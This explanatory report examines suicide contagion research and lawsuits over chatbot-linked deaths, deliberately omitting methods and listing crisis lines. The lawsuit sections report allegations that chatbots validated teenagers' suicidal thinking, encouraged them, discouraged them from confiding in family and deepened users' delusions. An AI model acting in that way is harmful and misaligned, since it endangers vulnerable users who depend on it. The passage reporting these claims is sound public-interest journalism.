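# Suicide contagion risk in public campaigns and news coverage about chatbot-linked deaths

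## What is suicide contagion, and which deaths have been linked to chatbots?

Suicide contagion is the process by which exposure to one person's suicide, directly or through media, raises the risk of suicidal behaviour in others. Researchers have studied it for about fifty years, mostly in connection with newspapers, television and celebrity deaths. Since 2023, and far more since August 2025, reporters have covered the suicides of people who had talked at length with an AI chatbot. A case is a "chatbot-linked death" if relatives, plaintiffs in a lawsuit or journalists say that the conversations played a part. Many of the families who speak out want AI companies to change their products, but the publicity could put other vulnerable people at risk.

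This text does not name suicide methods or places of death, or quote final messages, because a reader who is already struggling may identify with the person who died and copy what they did. Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists crisis centres in other countries.

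### Werther and Papageno

Canada's suicide crisis helpline, 988.ca, uses the term "suicide exposure effects" instead of "contagion" because it says "contagion" can add to the stigma around suicide. The word is also misleading because it suggests that suicide spreads like flu to anyone nearby. Researchers think most people who read about a suicide come to no harm, and their concern is for the minority who were already vulnerable. This report uses "contagion" because researchers still do. The helpline also says that open conversation about suicide does not produce exposure effects, and that people need it to feel able to ask for help. It warns against widely sharing excessive detail about a particular death.

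The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after the media portray a suicide. The name comes from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero takes his own life after the woman he loves marries someone else. Stories soon spread across Europe of young men who had died imitating him, and Leipzig banned the book. The evidence for these deaths is anecdotal, so nobody knows how many there were. In a 1974 paper, the American sociologist David Phillips compared US suicide statistics with front-page suicide stories in the New York Times, found more suicides than expected after the stories, and named the rise the Werther effect.

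The opposite is the Papageno effect, a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after media stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a suicide researcher in Vienna, and his colleagues named it in 2010 after the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* (1791). Papageno believes he has lost the woman he loves and prepares to end his life, until three boys remind him of another way to reach her. Publicity could in principle raise or lower suicides, depending on the story, though researchers still disagree about how large either effect is.

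### The deaths that drew most publicity

The first chatbot-linked death to get wide attention was in Belgium. In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported, using a pseudonym, that a man in his thirties had died after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow told the paper she believed he would still be alive without those conversations. She also said he had already become deeply anxious about climate change. Chai Research, the app's developer, said it had added a supportive message that appears when a user raises suicide. The story relied on the widow's account and chat logs she had shared, and no court case is known to have followed.

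The American lawsuits began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death that February of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She alleges that her son used one of the characters compulsively for months and confided suicidal thoughts to it, and that its replies then encouraged him. Character Technologies denied the allegations. The judge let most of the family's claims go forward and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

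In January 2026, Google and Character.AI settled with Garcia and other parents. The terms were still undisclosed that March, according to *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a New York Times article about the parents' campaign reprinted in The Star. A Character.AI spokesperson, quoted in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026), called it "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" that families had brought over alleged injuries to minors. The cases ended without a trial or a finding on what had caused the deaths.

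On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for homework in autumn 2024. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), they claim that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents also allege that it gave him harmful information and encouragement.

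OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025), the company argued that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken terms that forbid using it for self-harm, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also objected that the family had published selected parts of his chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. The family's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, called the attempt to shift liability disingenuous.

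The 100 referrals show that the product was responding to signs of danger, which supports the company's case, but also that the conversation continued after each one. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing to chat does not interrupt harmful engagement. Whether the referrals count for or against the company depends on what was said before and after them, and most of that is in the sealed transcripts.

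Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Four concern suicides, of people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, and the other three concern psychological injuries to living people. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports that all seven allege OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o and cut short its safety testing. The plaintiffs in the four death cases also make a more unusual argument, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes from the court papers. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and the families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke that law. OpenAI responded publicly that month in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), saying it would start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

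After a hearing on 30 January 2026, the court grouped a first set of 12 suits, including the Raines', under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One San Francisco court now handles the pretrial stages of suits filed in several counties. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, explains that this is because the suits raise common questions of law and fact.

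The suits also extend to chatbots other than ChatGPT and to a murder-suicide. In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT deepened her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and then himself. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a parallel federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In March 2026 Edelson PC filed what it describes as the first wrongful-death suit over Google's chatbot, Gemini, on behalf of a father who alleges that Gemini drew his 36-year-old son into a delusional world before the son's suicide. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

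Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did the same on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception, alleging that OpenAI told parents and others that its products were safe when they were not. Suicide is one of several harms the states cite, along with violence, bad medical advice and the collection of children's data. Unlike a bereaved family, a state might win without proving what caused any particular death, because a deception claim depends largely on what a company told its customers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so, according to *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (Associated Press, 2026).

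On the same day as the eight states, a Lebanese father, Charbel Habib, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of his 15-year-old son in April 2026. His lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT led the boy, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that gave him a hopeless view of life. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report of 1 December, counts his case among 33 now coordinated before Judge Ethan Schulman. The two sides are arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The distinction matters because, under strict product liability, a maker is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service and falls outside that law.

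The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Some of the 33 plaintiffs are alive and suing over delusions or breakdowns, and many bereaved families presumably never call a lawyer. Meetali Jain, who founded Tech Justice Law, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that around 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024. That figure also covers problems ranging from lost sleep and emotional dependency to suicide.

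### Why "linked" does not mean "caused"

The Canadian helpline describes suicide as usually the result of a complex range of factors, which is the common view among people who work in prevention. Lawyers on both sides have reasons to present it as simpler. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, about one of the November suits, states that a 17-year-old died "because of" the chatbot's design. That is a single-cause explanation, which attributes a suicide to one factor and omits the others. OpenAI, in contrast, emphasizes Adam Raine's earlier risk factors, as though a person already at risk could not also be harmed by what he read. Both could be true of the same death. California law allows for this, since a plaintiff in a negligence case generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and other factors may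 also have contributed.

Distressing chat logs would exist for many suicides even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them. The World Health Organization's estimates come to roughly 9 suicides a year for every 100,000 people, and in October 2025 Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If the chatbot made no difference and those users died by suicide at the world average rate, about 72,000 of them would die that way each year. The figure is very rough because the users are not a cross-section of humanity, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion. Some of those people would have talked to the chatbot about how they felt. OpenAI's own analysis, which Tuquero cites, found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15% of weekly users, or some 1.2 million people a week.

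This arithmetic does not rule out harm from the companies' products. If chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 1%, the same rough assumptions would imply around 700 additional deaths a year, and no one could identify them by reading individual logs. A log can still be good evidence about the product, because it can show that a user disclosed a plan and received a dangerous reply, which is a serious failing whatever happened next. But it cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. To estimate how chatbots affect suicide risk in general, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use them, or who used versions with different safeguards.

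It is also difficult to prove that a news story caused a suicide. A person may die by suicide after reading a newspaper story about one without the story having caused the death. Researchers who study the Werther effect mostly address this by comparing the number of deaths across whole populations before and after a story, but they can seldom tell which deaths the story contributed to. Anyone who requires strict proof before blaming a chatbot for a suicide should apply the same standard to news stories.

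To hold a chatbot company to account, a family has to show what the user disclosed, what the chatbot replied, how specific the reply was, and whether the exchange continued until the death. Much of this appears in the complaint, the public document that opens a US civil lawsuit, and reporters can quote it the same day, before anyone has tested the claims. But guidelines on reporting suicide advise against including the method, the place or the contents of any note. A chat log may contain all of these, in the words of a young person with whom other young people can easily identify. If reporters leave out everything the guidelines warn about, readers may be unable to judge whether the company did anything wrong, but printing it may expose thousands of people to material that the family says should never have reached the user.

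## Does publicity about a suicide lead to more suicides?

Publicity about a suicide probably does lead to more suicides if the person who died was famous and the coverage was heavy. In the month after such a death, suicides in the general population tend to be several per cent higher than researchers would otherwise expect, and this has happened in enough countries that chance is unlikely to explain it. The size of the effect is uncertain even for celebrities, and there is much less evidence about the deaths of people who were not famous.

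### Phillips's front pages

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1897 that one suicide might prompt a few others nearby but could not change a national suicide rate, and that the imitators would have died by suicide anyway. Most researchers accepted this view until 1974, when David Phillips named the Werther effect in his study *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*.

Phillips listed the suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he compared the number of suicides nationwide that month with the average for the same month in the years before and after. If a story ran after the 23rd, he used the following month instead. One story ran in November 1965, for example, when there were 1,710 suicides. The figures for November 1964 and November 1966 were 1,639 and 1,665, which average 1,652, so Phillips counted 58 more deaths than expected.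 Comparing the same month across years controls for seasonal variation, and averaging the years on either side controls for any steady trend.

Suicides were higher than expected after 26 of 33 stories and lower after the other seven. If the stories had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,500 times. The excess averaged about 58 deaths per story over the month of the story and the month after. The timing is also consistent with the stories having an effect, since Phillips found no rise in the month before a story. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess fell in that month, compared with 47% for stories in the second half, where the rest came the next month.

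### What the 2020 meta-analysis found

Researchers have since published more than 150 studies on the subject, and for a long time their findings conflicted. A 2005 review of 55 of these studies found an apparent Werther effect in only 36%, but it counted whether each study had found a rise in suicides without accounting for the size of the rise or the quality of the study.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate. It included only studies that compared actual suicides before and after the coverage, over no more than two months. There were 31 such studies, from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. Twenty were interrupted time series, which project the earlier pattern of deaths forward and compare it with the actual numbers. Ten compared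 deaths before and after coverage across several places or events, and one made a single before-and-after comparison. The main estimates leave out 11 studies that the team judged at serious risk of bias, including Phillips's.

| Coverage and outcome | Studies | Change in suicides | 95% interval | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity suicide, all suicides | 14 | 13% rise | 8% to 18% rise | 28 days |
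| Celebrity suicide, deaths by the reported method | 11 | 30% rise | 18% to 44% rise | 28 days |
| Any coverage of suicide, for each extra article | 5 | 0.2% rise | 0.3% fall to 0.8% rise | 1 day |

The last row of the table measures the effect of one additional article of almost any kind, not the effect of the publicity around one death. It is therefore poor evidence that coverage of ordinary people's suicides has no effect, although it is the source of that common claim.

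The 13% figure is an average across very different events. More than 80% of the variation between the celebrity studies reflected real differences rather than chance. The rise was about 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were little known. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues included regional politicians and a hotel owner. Results from single countries also vary. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of the reports. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* describes a Japanese study of 109 celebrity suicides between 1989 and 2010 that found an immediate rise of 4.7%.

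*Popular media as a double-edged sword*, a 2021 paper, reports about 48,000 suicides a year in the United States, or 4,000 in an average month. A 13% rise for one month would mean 520 additional deaths (4,000 × 0.13). The ends of the interval, 8% and 18%, would mean 320 and 720 additional deaths.

### The months after Robin Williams died

The best-known American estimate concerns the actor and comedian Robin Williams, who died in August 2014. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) uses an interrupted time series and is a good example of the method.

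Researchers fitted a statistical model to the monthly number of US suicides from January 1999 to July 2014, the month before Robin Williams died. To forecast August, a model of this type starts from July's figure, adds the change between July and August of the previous year, and corrects for part of its own recent errors. The researchers continued the forecast to December to estimate how many suicides would have occurred each month if the old pattern had continued. For August, they expected 3,586 suicides, with a 95% prediction interval of 3,399 to 3,782. The actual number was 4,003, well above that interval, which means there were 417 excess deaths (the actual number minus the forecast).

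From August to December there were 18,690 suicides, 1,841 (10.9%) more than the expected 16,849. Fink and colleagues report a 9.85% increase, apparently because they divided the excess by the actual deaths instead of the expected ones.

Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) mistakenly describe the 1,841 as an increase on the same months of the previous year. The difference is small for August, when there were 3,580 suicides in 2013 and the forecast for 2014 was 3,586. But US suicides had been rising in most years, so a comparison with the year before will usually count some of that growth as an effect of the news. Phillips's averaging understates the effect here. Because suicides in August 2015 were still very high, it gives an expected figure of 3,746 for August 2014, which would have cut the August excess from 417 to 257.

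The forecast seems sound, because predictions made the same way for the last five months of 2013 matched the actual numbers. Deaths by the method Williams had used, which many newspapers reported in detail, were 32% above forecast, while deaths by all other methods combined were 3% above. It is hard to think of an economic or social change that would mainly raise deaths by that one method, starting in the month he died.

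Fink and colleagues also argue that the rise was largest among men and people close to Williams's age, but this claim is much weaker. Their table puts deaths about 11% above forecast for men and 10% for women. The age group they single out is 30 to 44, while Williams was 63. That group had the most excess deaths, but the largest percentage rise over the forecast was among those aged 12 to 19, with 1,016 deaths against 841 expected, or 21% more. Either young people were especially susceptible, or youth suicide was already rising faster than the model allowed for. In Australia, by contrast, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that deaths by the same method rose especially among men aged 45 to 64.

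Monthly suicide counts also stayed near the upper edge of the prediction interval throughout 2015, long after most newspapers had stopped writing about Williams. This could mean that something else began pushing US suicides up at about the same time, and that it caused some of the 1,841 excess suicides attributed to his death. The sharp peak in September 2014, 17% above forecast, is easier to connect with the news than the smaller excess in December.

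### Nineteenth-century Austria

Nearly all this research looks at effects over days or weeks. Mestas and Arendt (2023), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, asked whether years of bad reporting could permanently raise a country's suicide rate. Their study often comes up because of its size. For it, 17 coders read 14,638 articles dating from 1819 to 1899. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026), a recent meta-analysis of reporting guidelines, cites it as one of the largest studies in the field but does not mention the articles' dates.

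The coders scored each article on how much it revealed about the method, the place and the person, and on how prominently the newspaper ran it. Mestas and Arendt combined these scores with the number of articles per year to measure the amount of bad reporting. Both this measure and the suicide rate followed an S-shaped curve over the century, with the suicide rate rising from about 4 to about 19 per 100,000 people. Bad reporting rose fastest around 1867 and suicides around 1872. Years with bigger increases in bad reporting also had bigger increases in suicides, and this held after the researchers adjusted for six other measures, including consumer prices and democratisation.

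Newspaper reporting therefore got worse before suicides rose, as one would expect if it contributed to them. However, a further test found that reporting predicted later suicides and that suicides also predicted later reporting, presumably because newspapers wrote more about suicide when there was more of it. Few articles survive from the early decades, so for their main test Mestas and Arendt replaced the yearly reporting scores with the smooth curve they had drawn through them. Anything else that rose along a similar curve a few years before suicides did would probably have passed the same test. Austria was industrialising and moving to the cities at the time, and none of the six controls measures those changes directly. Mestas and Arendt say that they cannot prove cause. Their result is compatible with a slow effect of the press, but it adds little to the case that a particular burst of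 coverage leads to more suicides today.

### Could something else explain the rise?

All of these are ecological studies, which compare whole populations and cannot show whether the people who died had seen the news. Experiments could control who sees the coverage, but no ethics committee would approve one that measured deaths, so studies of individuals mostly measure mood or suicidal thoughts. Researchers therefore have to argue for cause and effect by ruling out other explanations.

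Phillips found that suicides rose after the stories and not before them, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that newspapers print more suicide stories when suicides are already rising. Celebrity suicides also help test that explanation, because editors cover a film star's death whatever the suicide rate is that month.

Publication bias is a more serious worry. If researchers publish the celebrity cases that were followed by a rise in suicides but not the others, the average will be too high. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, on South Korea, notes that most earlier work examined single or self-selected cases, often without saying how the researchers had chosen them. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of this bias in the studies they pooled. Studies with small or null effects seemed to be missing, and a standard statistical test for this was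 positive. Studies of one celebrity also showed a rise of 17%, compared with 8% for studies of several. Selective publication would produce this difference, but single-celebrity studies also tend to be about more famous people.

Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about Robin Williams. The 13% estimate fell to 10% when the team kept only one of these, and also when they added the studies at serious risk of bias. Ten per cent, or about 400 deaths in the American example, is therefore a safer working figure. Unpublished studies could lower it further, though it would take a great many to bring it to zero.

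People might also be grieving someone they admired rather than imitating the death. Phillips tested this by looking at the deaths of eight US presidents, which should have raised suicides if public mourning does. Suicides rose after five of the deaths and fell after three, about what chance would produce. He added that most of the people in his front-page stories had not been widely known and many had been in trouble with the law, so widespread mourning for them was unlikely. But the test was small, and a president's death may also draw people together in a way that protects them. Grief is a more plausible part of the explanation for Williams, whom millions of people had watched since childhood, though the 32% rise in deaths by the same method suggests it was not the only cause.

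If people are responding to the death itself rather than to how it is reported, careful reporting can do only so much, because they will hear about the death anyway. Fink and colleagues blamed sensational coverage, but Carmichael and Whitley (2019) noted in *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* that Fink and colleagues had not analysed its content. Fink and colleagues also mention the contrasting case of the singer Kurt Cobain, who died in 1994. Researchers found little change in suicides in his home area, where reporting was restrained and included prevention messages, but they did not count deaths anywhere else.

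If coverage causes suicides, more coverage should cause more of them. Phillips grouped the suicide stories he studied by how many days they had spent on the front page of the New York Daily News, and the rise in suicides was larger with each additional day, from zero to four. The probability of getting that order by chance was one in 120. Ha and Yang found a stronger response in South Korea when more articles appeared. *Is the narrative the message?*, a study of 6,367 newspaper articles in Toronto from 2011 to 2014, reports the same kind of dose-response pattern for stories the researchers had classed as potentially harmful.

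A dose-response pattern is weaker evidence for news coverage than for a drug, because doctors set a drug's dose, while editors give more days and more articles to the people their readers care about most. The same pattern would appear if the person's fame caused the extra suicides and the number of articles made no difference. Phillips partly addressed this problem by comparing countries. When an American suicide was front-page news in New York but not in the Daily Mirror, then Britain's most popular newspaper, suicides rose more in the United States than in Britain. After the two stories that the Mirror did put on its front page, British suicides rose by an average of 13.5%. Although two stories is a small sample and a death may matter more to people in the country where it happened, the comparison is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

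Durkheim objected that publicity only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. If he was right, suicides should fall below the forecast after the coverage ends. They did not do so in the United States after 2014, though whatever kept the numbers high in 2015 could have hidden a dip.

Heavy coverage of celebrity suicides probably causes some additional deaths. The strongest evidence is the rise in deaths by the same method, which is hard to explain otherwise. It is still unclear how much of the total increase comes from the coverage and how much from the bare news that someone has died.

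### The argument over *13 Reasons Why*

The Netflix drama *13 Reasons Why*, which premiered in spring 2017, tells the story of a teenage girl's suicide and the classmates she blames for it. The 2020 meta-analysis does not cover it because it is fiction, but the dispute over the show's effects shows how much these estimates depend on the forecast.

In 2019 Jeffrey Bridge and his colleagues reported that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 had exceeded their forecast in the months after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*. The increase was only in boys, which was unexpected because the series is about a girl. Daniel Romer, who studies media and young people at the University of Pennsylvania, reexamined the same monthly figures in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He argued that youth suicide had been climbing since 2008 and that the forecast had ignored this. Among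 males aged 15 to 19, the rate rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017. With a nearly flat forecast, that whole rise would look like an effect of the series.

After removing the long-term trend, Romer still found a rise in suicides among boys in April 2017, the first full month after the release. He found an equally large rise in March, before anyone could have watched the series, and nothing unusual over the three months that followed. Among girls, he found a rise only in April, and it was too small to distinguish from chance.

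Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that boys could identify with the main character's distress, and that boys account for most suicide deaths at that age. They also suggested that advance publicity for the series might explain the March result. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that no contagion researcher would expect a promotion to have as much effect as the programme itself.

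Romer is more convincing about March, because trailers are a weak explanation for a rise that began before the series was released. But his method is biased against finding a lasting effect. He fitted his trend line to all 60 months from 2013 to 2017, including the nine months after the release. If the series had caused a lasting rise, some of that rise would have bent the line upwards, and he would have subtracted it as background. Bridge's forecast avoids this because it uses only months before the release, but it would miss a trend that was speeding up.

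Later studies have produced conflicting results. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a 2023 review, describes an Ontario study that found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, a rise of 18%. It also describes a 2022 paper by Romer, covering Americans aged 10 to 29 and the first two seasons, which found no effect after adjusting for long-term trends and time of year. The series may have harmed some viewers and helped others, in which case a national total would show only the net effect. In a survey about the second season, Romer and his colleagues found that some vulnerable viewers who watched to the end felt less suicidal afterwards, while those who stopped partway were worse off.

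Youth suicide was already rising in 2014, so some of the 21% increase among 12- to 19-year-olds after Robin Williams died may also reflect that earlier trend.

### When the person was not famous

For people who were unknown until newspapers reported their deaths, the closest available estimate is the 0.2% increase in suicides per article in the 2020 meta-analysis, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the five studies behind it come from Taiwan and Hong Kong. The studies mostly searched newspapers for words connected with suicide, then checked whether suicides were higher the next day or week. This method counted reports on celebrities, reports on private people and articles about prevention together, so the effects of harmful and helpful articles could have cancelled out. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, say the result does not rule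 out an effect from certain types of reporting.

It is also of little use for estimating the effect of a big story. If each additional article multiplied suicides by the same small factor, which nobody has shown, fifty more articles would be associated with a rise of about 10%, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. A death that becomes national news can generate far more than fifty articles. The five studies establish little more than that one additional article on an ordinary day makes no detectable difference.

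There are better reasons to think that fame matters. The rise in suicides was twice as large after the deaths of entertainers as after those of other celebrities. A later researcher separated American newspaper stories about suicides from 1947 to 1977 into those about celebrities and those about other people, and found a significant national rise only after the celebrity suicides. Readers have known of a film star for years and don't feel the same attachment to a stranger named in a headline. It would be wrong to apply the 13% figure to the suicide of a private person.

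But the line between the two groups is unclear. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues classed the people in Phillips's study as celebrities, although Phillips wrote that most of them were not widely known before they died. They became known partly because their deaths were on the front page. The 2020 meta-analysis included the hotel owner because an Austrian newspaper ran an extraordinary series of reports about his death. In the Toronto study, the potentially harmful category included the suicides of people who were not famous if the article gave the method, but it also included celebrity suicides, so we can't tell from the result what either group contributed.

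Mestas and Arendt distinguish between identifying with a celebrity who died because one looks up to them and identifying with someone who died because they seem like oneself. Readers can identify with a private person only in the second way, but the effect could be strong for a teenager reading about another teenager, as in several of the chatbot lawsuits. The most relevant evidence comes from an American study of teenage suicide clusters by Madelyn Gould and colleagues. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, an October 2026 paper on imitation and violence, the study found that prominent newspaper coverage, particularly coverage that described the method, was associated with the start of such clusters. The study examined local groups of deaths, which a national total can easily miss.

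National statistics would probably not reveal a rise in suicides after coverage of one teenager's death unless the rise was considerably larger than the one researchers have measured for celebrities, or lasted for several months. For August 2014, Fink and colleagues expected 159 suicides among Americans aged 12 to 19. If coverage raised that number by 13% for the month, there would be about 21 more deaths. Their forecast for the whole population had a margin of nearly 200 deaths either way, too wide to detect 21 more. Even for teenagers alone, the count could be 30 above the forecast and still fall within the prediction interval.

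## Which features of a story raise the risk, and which lower it?

Describing a suicide method, especially an unfamiliar one, probably raises the risk of imitation more than anything else a journalist controls. Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis may lower the risk slightly. For most other features that guidelines warn about, the evidence is limited, and for one or two it mildly suggests a lower risk.

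### Four explanations of imitation

The most common explanation is social learning, in which people copy behaviour they see in others, especially those they admire or whose actions seem to have solved a problem. If this explains suicide contagion, unsympathetic people should attract fewer imitators. *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide* tested this with reports on all 179 people whose suicides the 13 largest Austrian newspapers covered by name between 1996 and 2006. Suicides among people similar to the person who died were more likely to rise in the next 28 days if that person had been a celebrity, and less likely if the newspaper had described them as a suspected or convicted criminal. Phillips's results fit less well, because he found a rise after front-page stories even though many of the people in them had been in trouble with the law.

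A second explanation is that people identify with the person in the story, who may be a celebrity they admire or someone like themselves. Two literature reviews, Sisask and Värnik's *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (2012) and *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, conclude that people are most likely to imitate someone of their own age and gender.

Describing the method can raise the risk. A news story may introduce a person in crisis to a method they had never thought of, or remove their doubt that a method would work. Repeated coverage can also raise the risk by making suicide seem a normal or inevitable response to trouble.

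Coverage that makes suicide seem normal is unlikely to be the main cause of short-term rises in deaths. If it were, deaths should rise among all sorts of people and by all sorts of methods. In the Austrian reports, the evidence of imitation was strongest for deaths that matched the reported one in age group, sex and method. After Robin Williams died, deaths by the method he had used rose about ten times as much, in percentage terms, as deaths by all other methods. Normalisation could still have slower effects that a 28-day study would miss.

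The Austrian researchers counted a death as similar only if it matched on all three characteristics, so their result can't show whether readers were identifying with the person who died or responding to information about a method.

### When newspapers publicise a new method

The best evidence that the method matters in its own right comes from places where a method was almost unknown until the media reported it. In the late 1990s, newspapers in one East Asian city covered a death by such a method in detail. Within about five years, the method accounted for roughly a quarter of the city's suicides and had also become common in a neighbouring territory. Deaths by other methods did not fall enough to offset the increase, so people were not simply switching methods.

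The city's economic slump at the time might explain why more people were suicidal, but not why so many died by a method hardly anyone there had used before. Word of mouth and the internet presumably helped spread the idea after the first reports, so newspapers may not be solely responsible. The first person in the story was not famous, which makes the case unusually relevant to the deaths of private individuals. An ordinary person's suicide can apparently have large effects if readers learn something new from the coverage.

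Between 1984 and 1987, journalists in Vienna covered a series of deaths by one method extensively and dramatically, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Reporting On Suicide*. A campaign in 1987 warned reporters about the possible effects and suggested other ways to cover the deaths. Over the next six months, suicides and attempts by that method fell by more than 80%, and the city's total number of suicides also fell. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single city, and an unusually high number of deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Reporters also changed several things at once, including the amount and tone of coverage, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from leaving out the details.

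### Comparing articles with the deaths that followed

Researchers test features one at a time by collecting every article about suicide in a region, recording what each one contains, and checking whether suicides rose or fell afterwards. The best-known study of this type, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), also named the Papageno effect. The researchers coded 497 articles published in Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. For each article, they subtracted the suicide rate in the week that began 14 days before publication from the rate in the week that began on the day of publication. They skipped the days in between because television or websites might have reported the story first. They counted only deaths in areas where the article reached more than 10% of the population.

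The table gives some of the results. A positive correlation means that suicides tended to rise after articles with that feature. The P value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the feature made no difference.

| Feature of the article | Number of articles | Correlation with change in suicides | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reports of the same event | (a count, not yes or no) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
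| Front page | 16 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Method in the headline | 69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Step-by-step account of the method | 107 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Place of death | 66 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Quotation from a note | 24 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Single-cause explanation | 148 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Photograph | 64 | −0.003 | 0.94 |
| Myths about suicide repeated as fact | 11 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Details of a support service | 28 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
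| Main focus on suicidal thoughts, without an attempt | 26 | −0.15 | 0.001 |

Most features that guidelines treat as harmful made no detectable difference. Even the statistically significant correlations are small. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the change in suicides.

There are two reasons not to read much into any single row of the table. First, the researchers tested about 45 features and found 11 significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Second, and more seriously, they treated each article as a separate observation. Articles published in the same area on the same day are followed by the same deaths, and all 497 articles appeared within 26 weeks. There were therefore far fewer independent observations than articles, so the true P values are larger than those in the table.

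The sizes of the changes also give reason to doubt that the articles caused them. The weekly suicide rate rose by an average of 0.14 per 100,000 people after articles made up mostly of statistics and research, one of the study's four types. Austria's rate was then about 17 per 100,000 people a year, or 0.33 a week. It is hard to believe that an article about suicide statistics raised the local rate by 40%. More likely, newspapers printed such articles in weeks when something else was happening.

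The 2010 study also reports that suicide rates changed more in areas where an article circulated widely (by 0.22 per 100,000, on average) than in areas where it did not (by 0.09). This does not establish a dose-response effect, because the comparison ignored whether rates rose or fell. The high-circulation areas had at most 3.5 million people, well under half of Austria's population, and rates in smaller populations vary more from week to week. That variation alone could have produced the gap, even if the articles had no effect.

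The other large dataset is the collection of Toronto articles. The research team first analysed them feature by feature, using the same two-week comparison as the Austrian researchers, and later grouped them by type of story in *Is the narrative the message?* Some results of the first analysis were unstable. Articles about one particular method came before a rise in suicides in the first two years of the data but not in the last two. Gould (2024), in *Breaking the silence suicide prevention media campaign in Oregon*, also describes the wider research as inconsistent about how following particular recommendations relates to suicide deaths.

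### The evidence for each harmful feature

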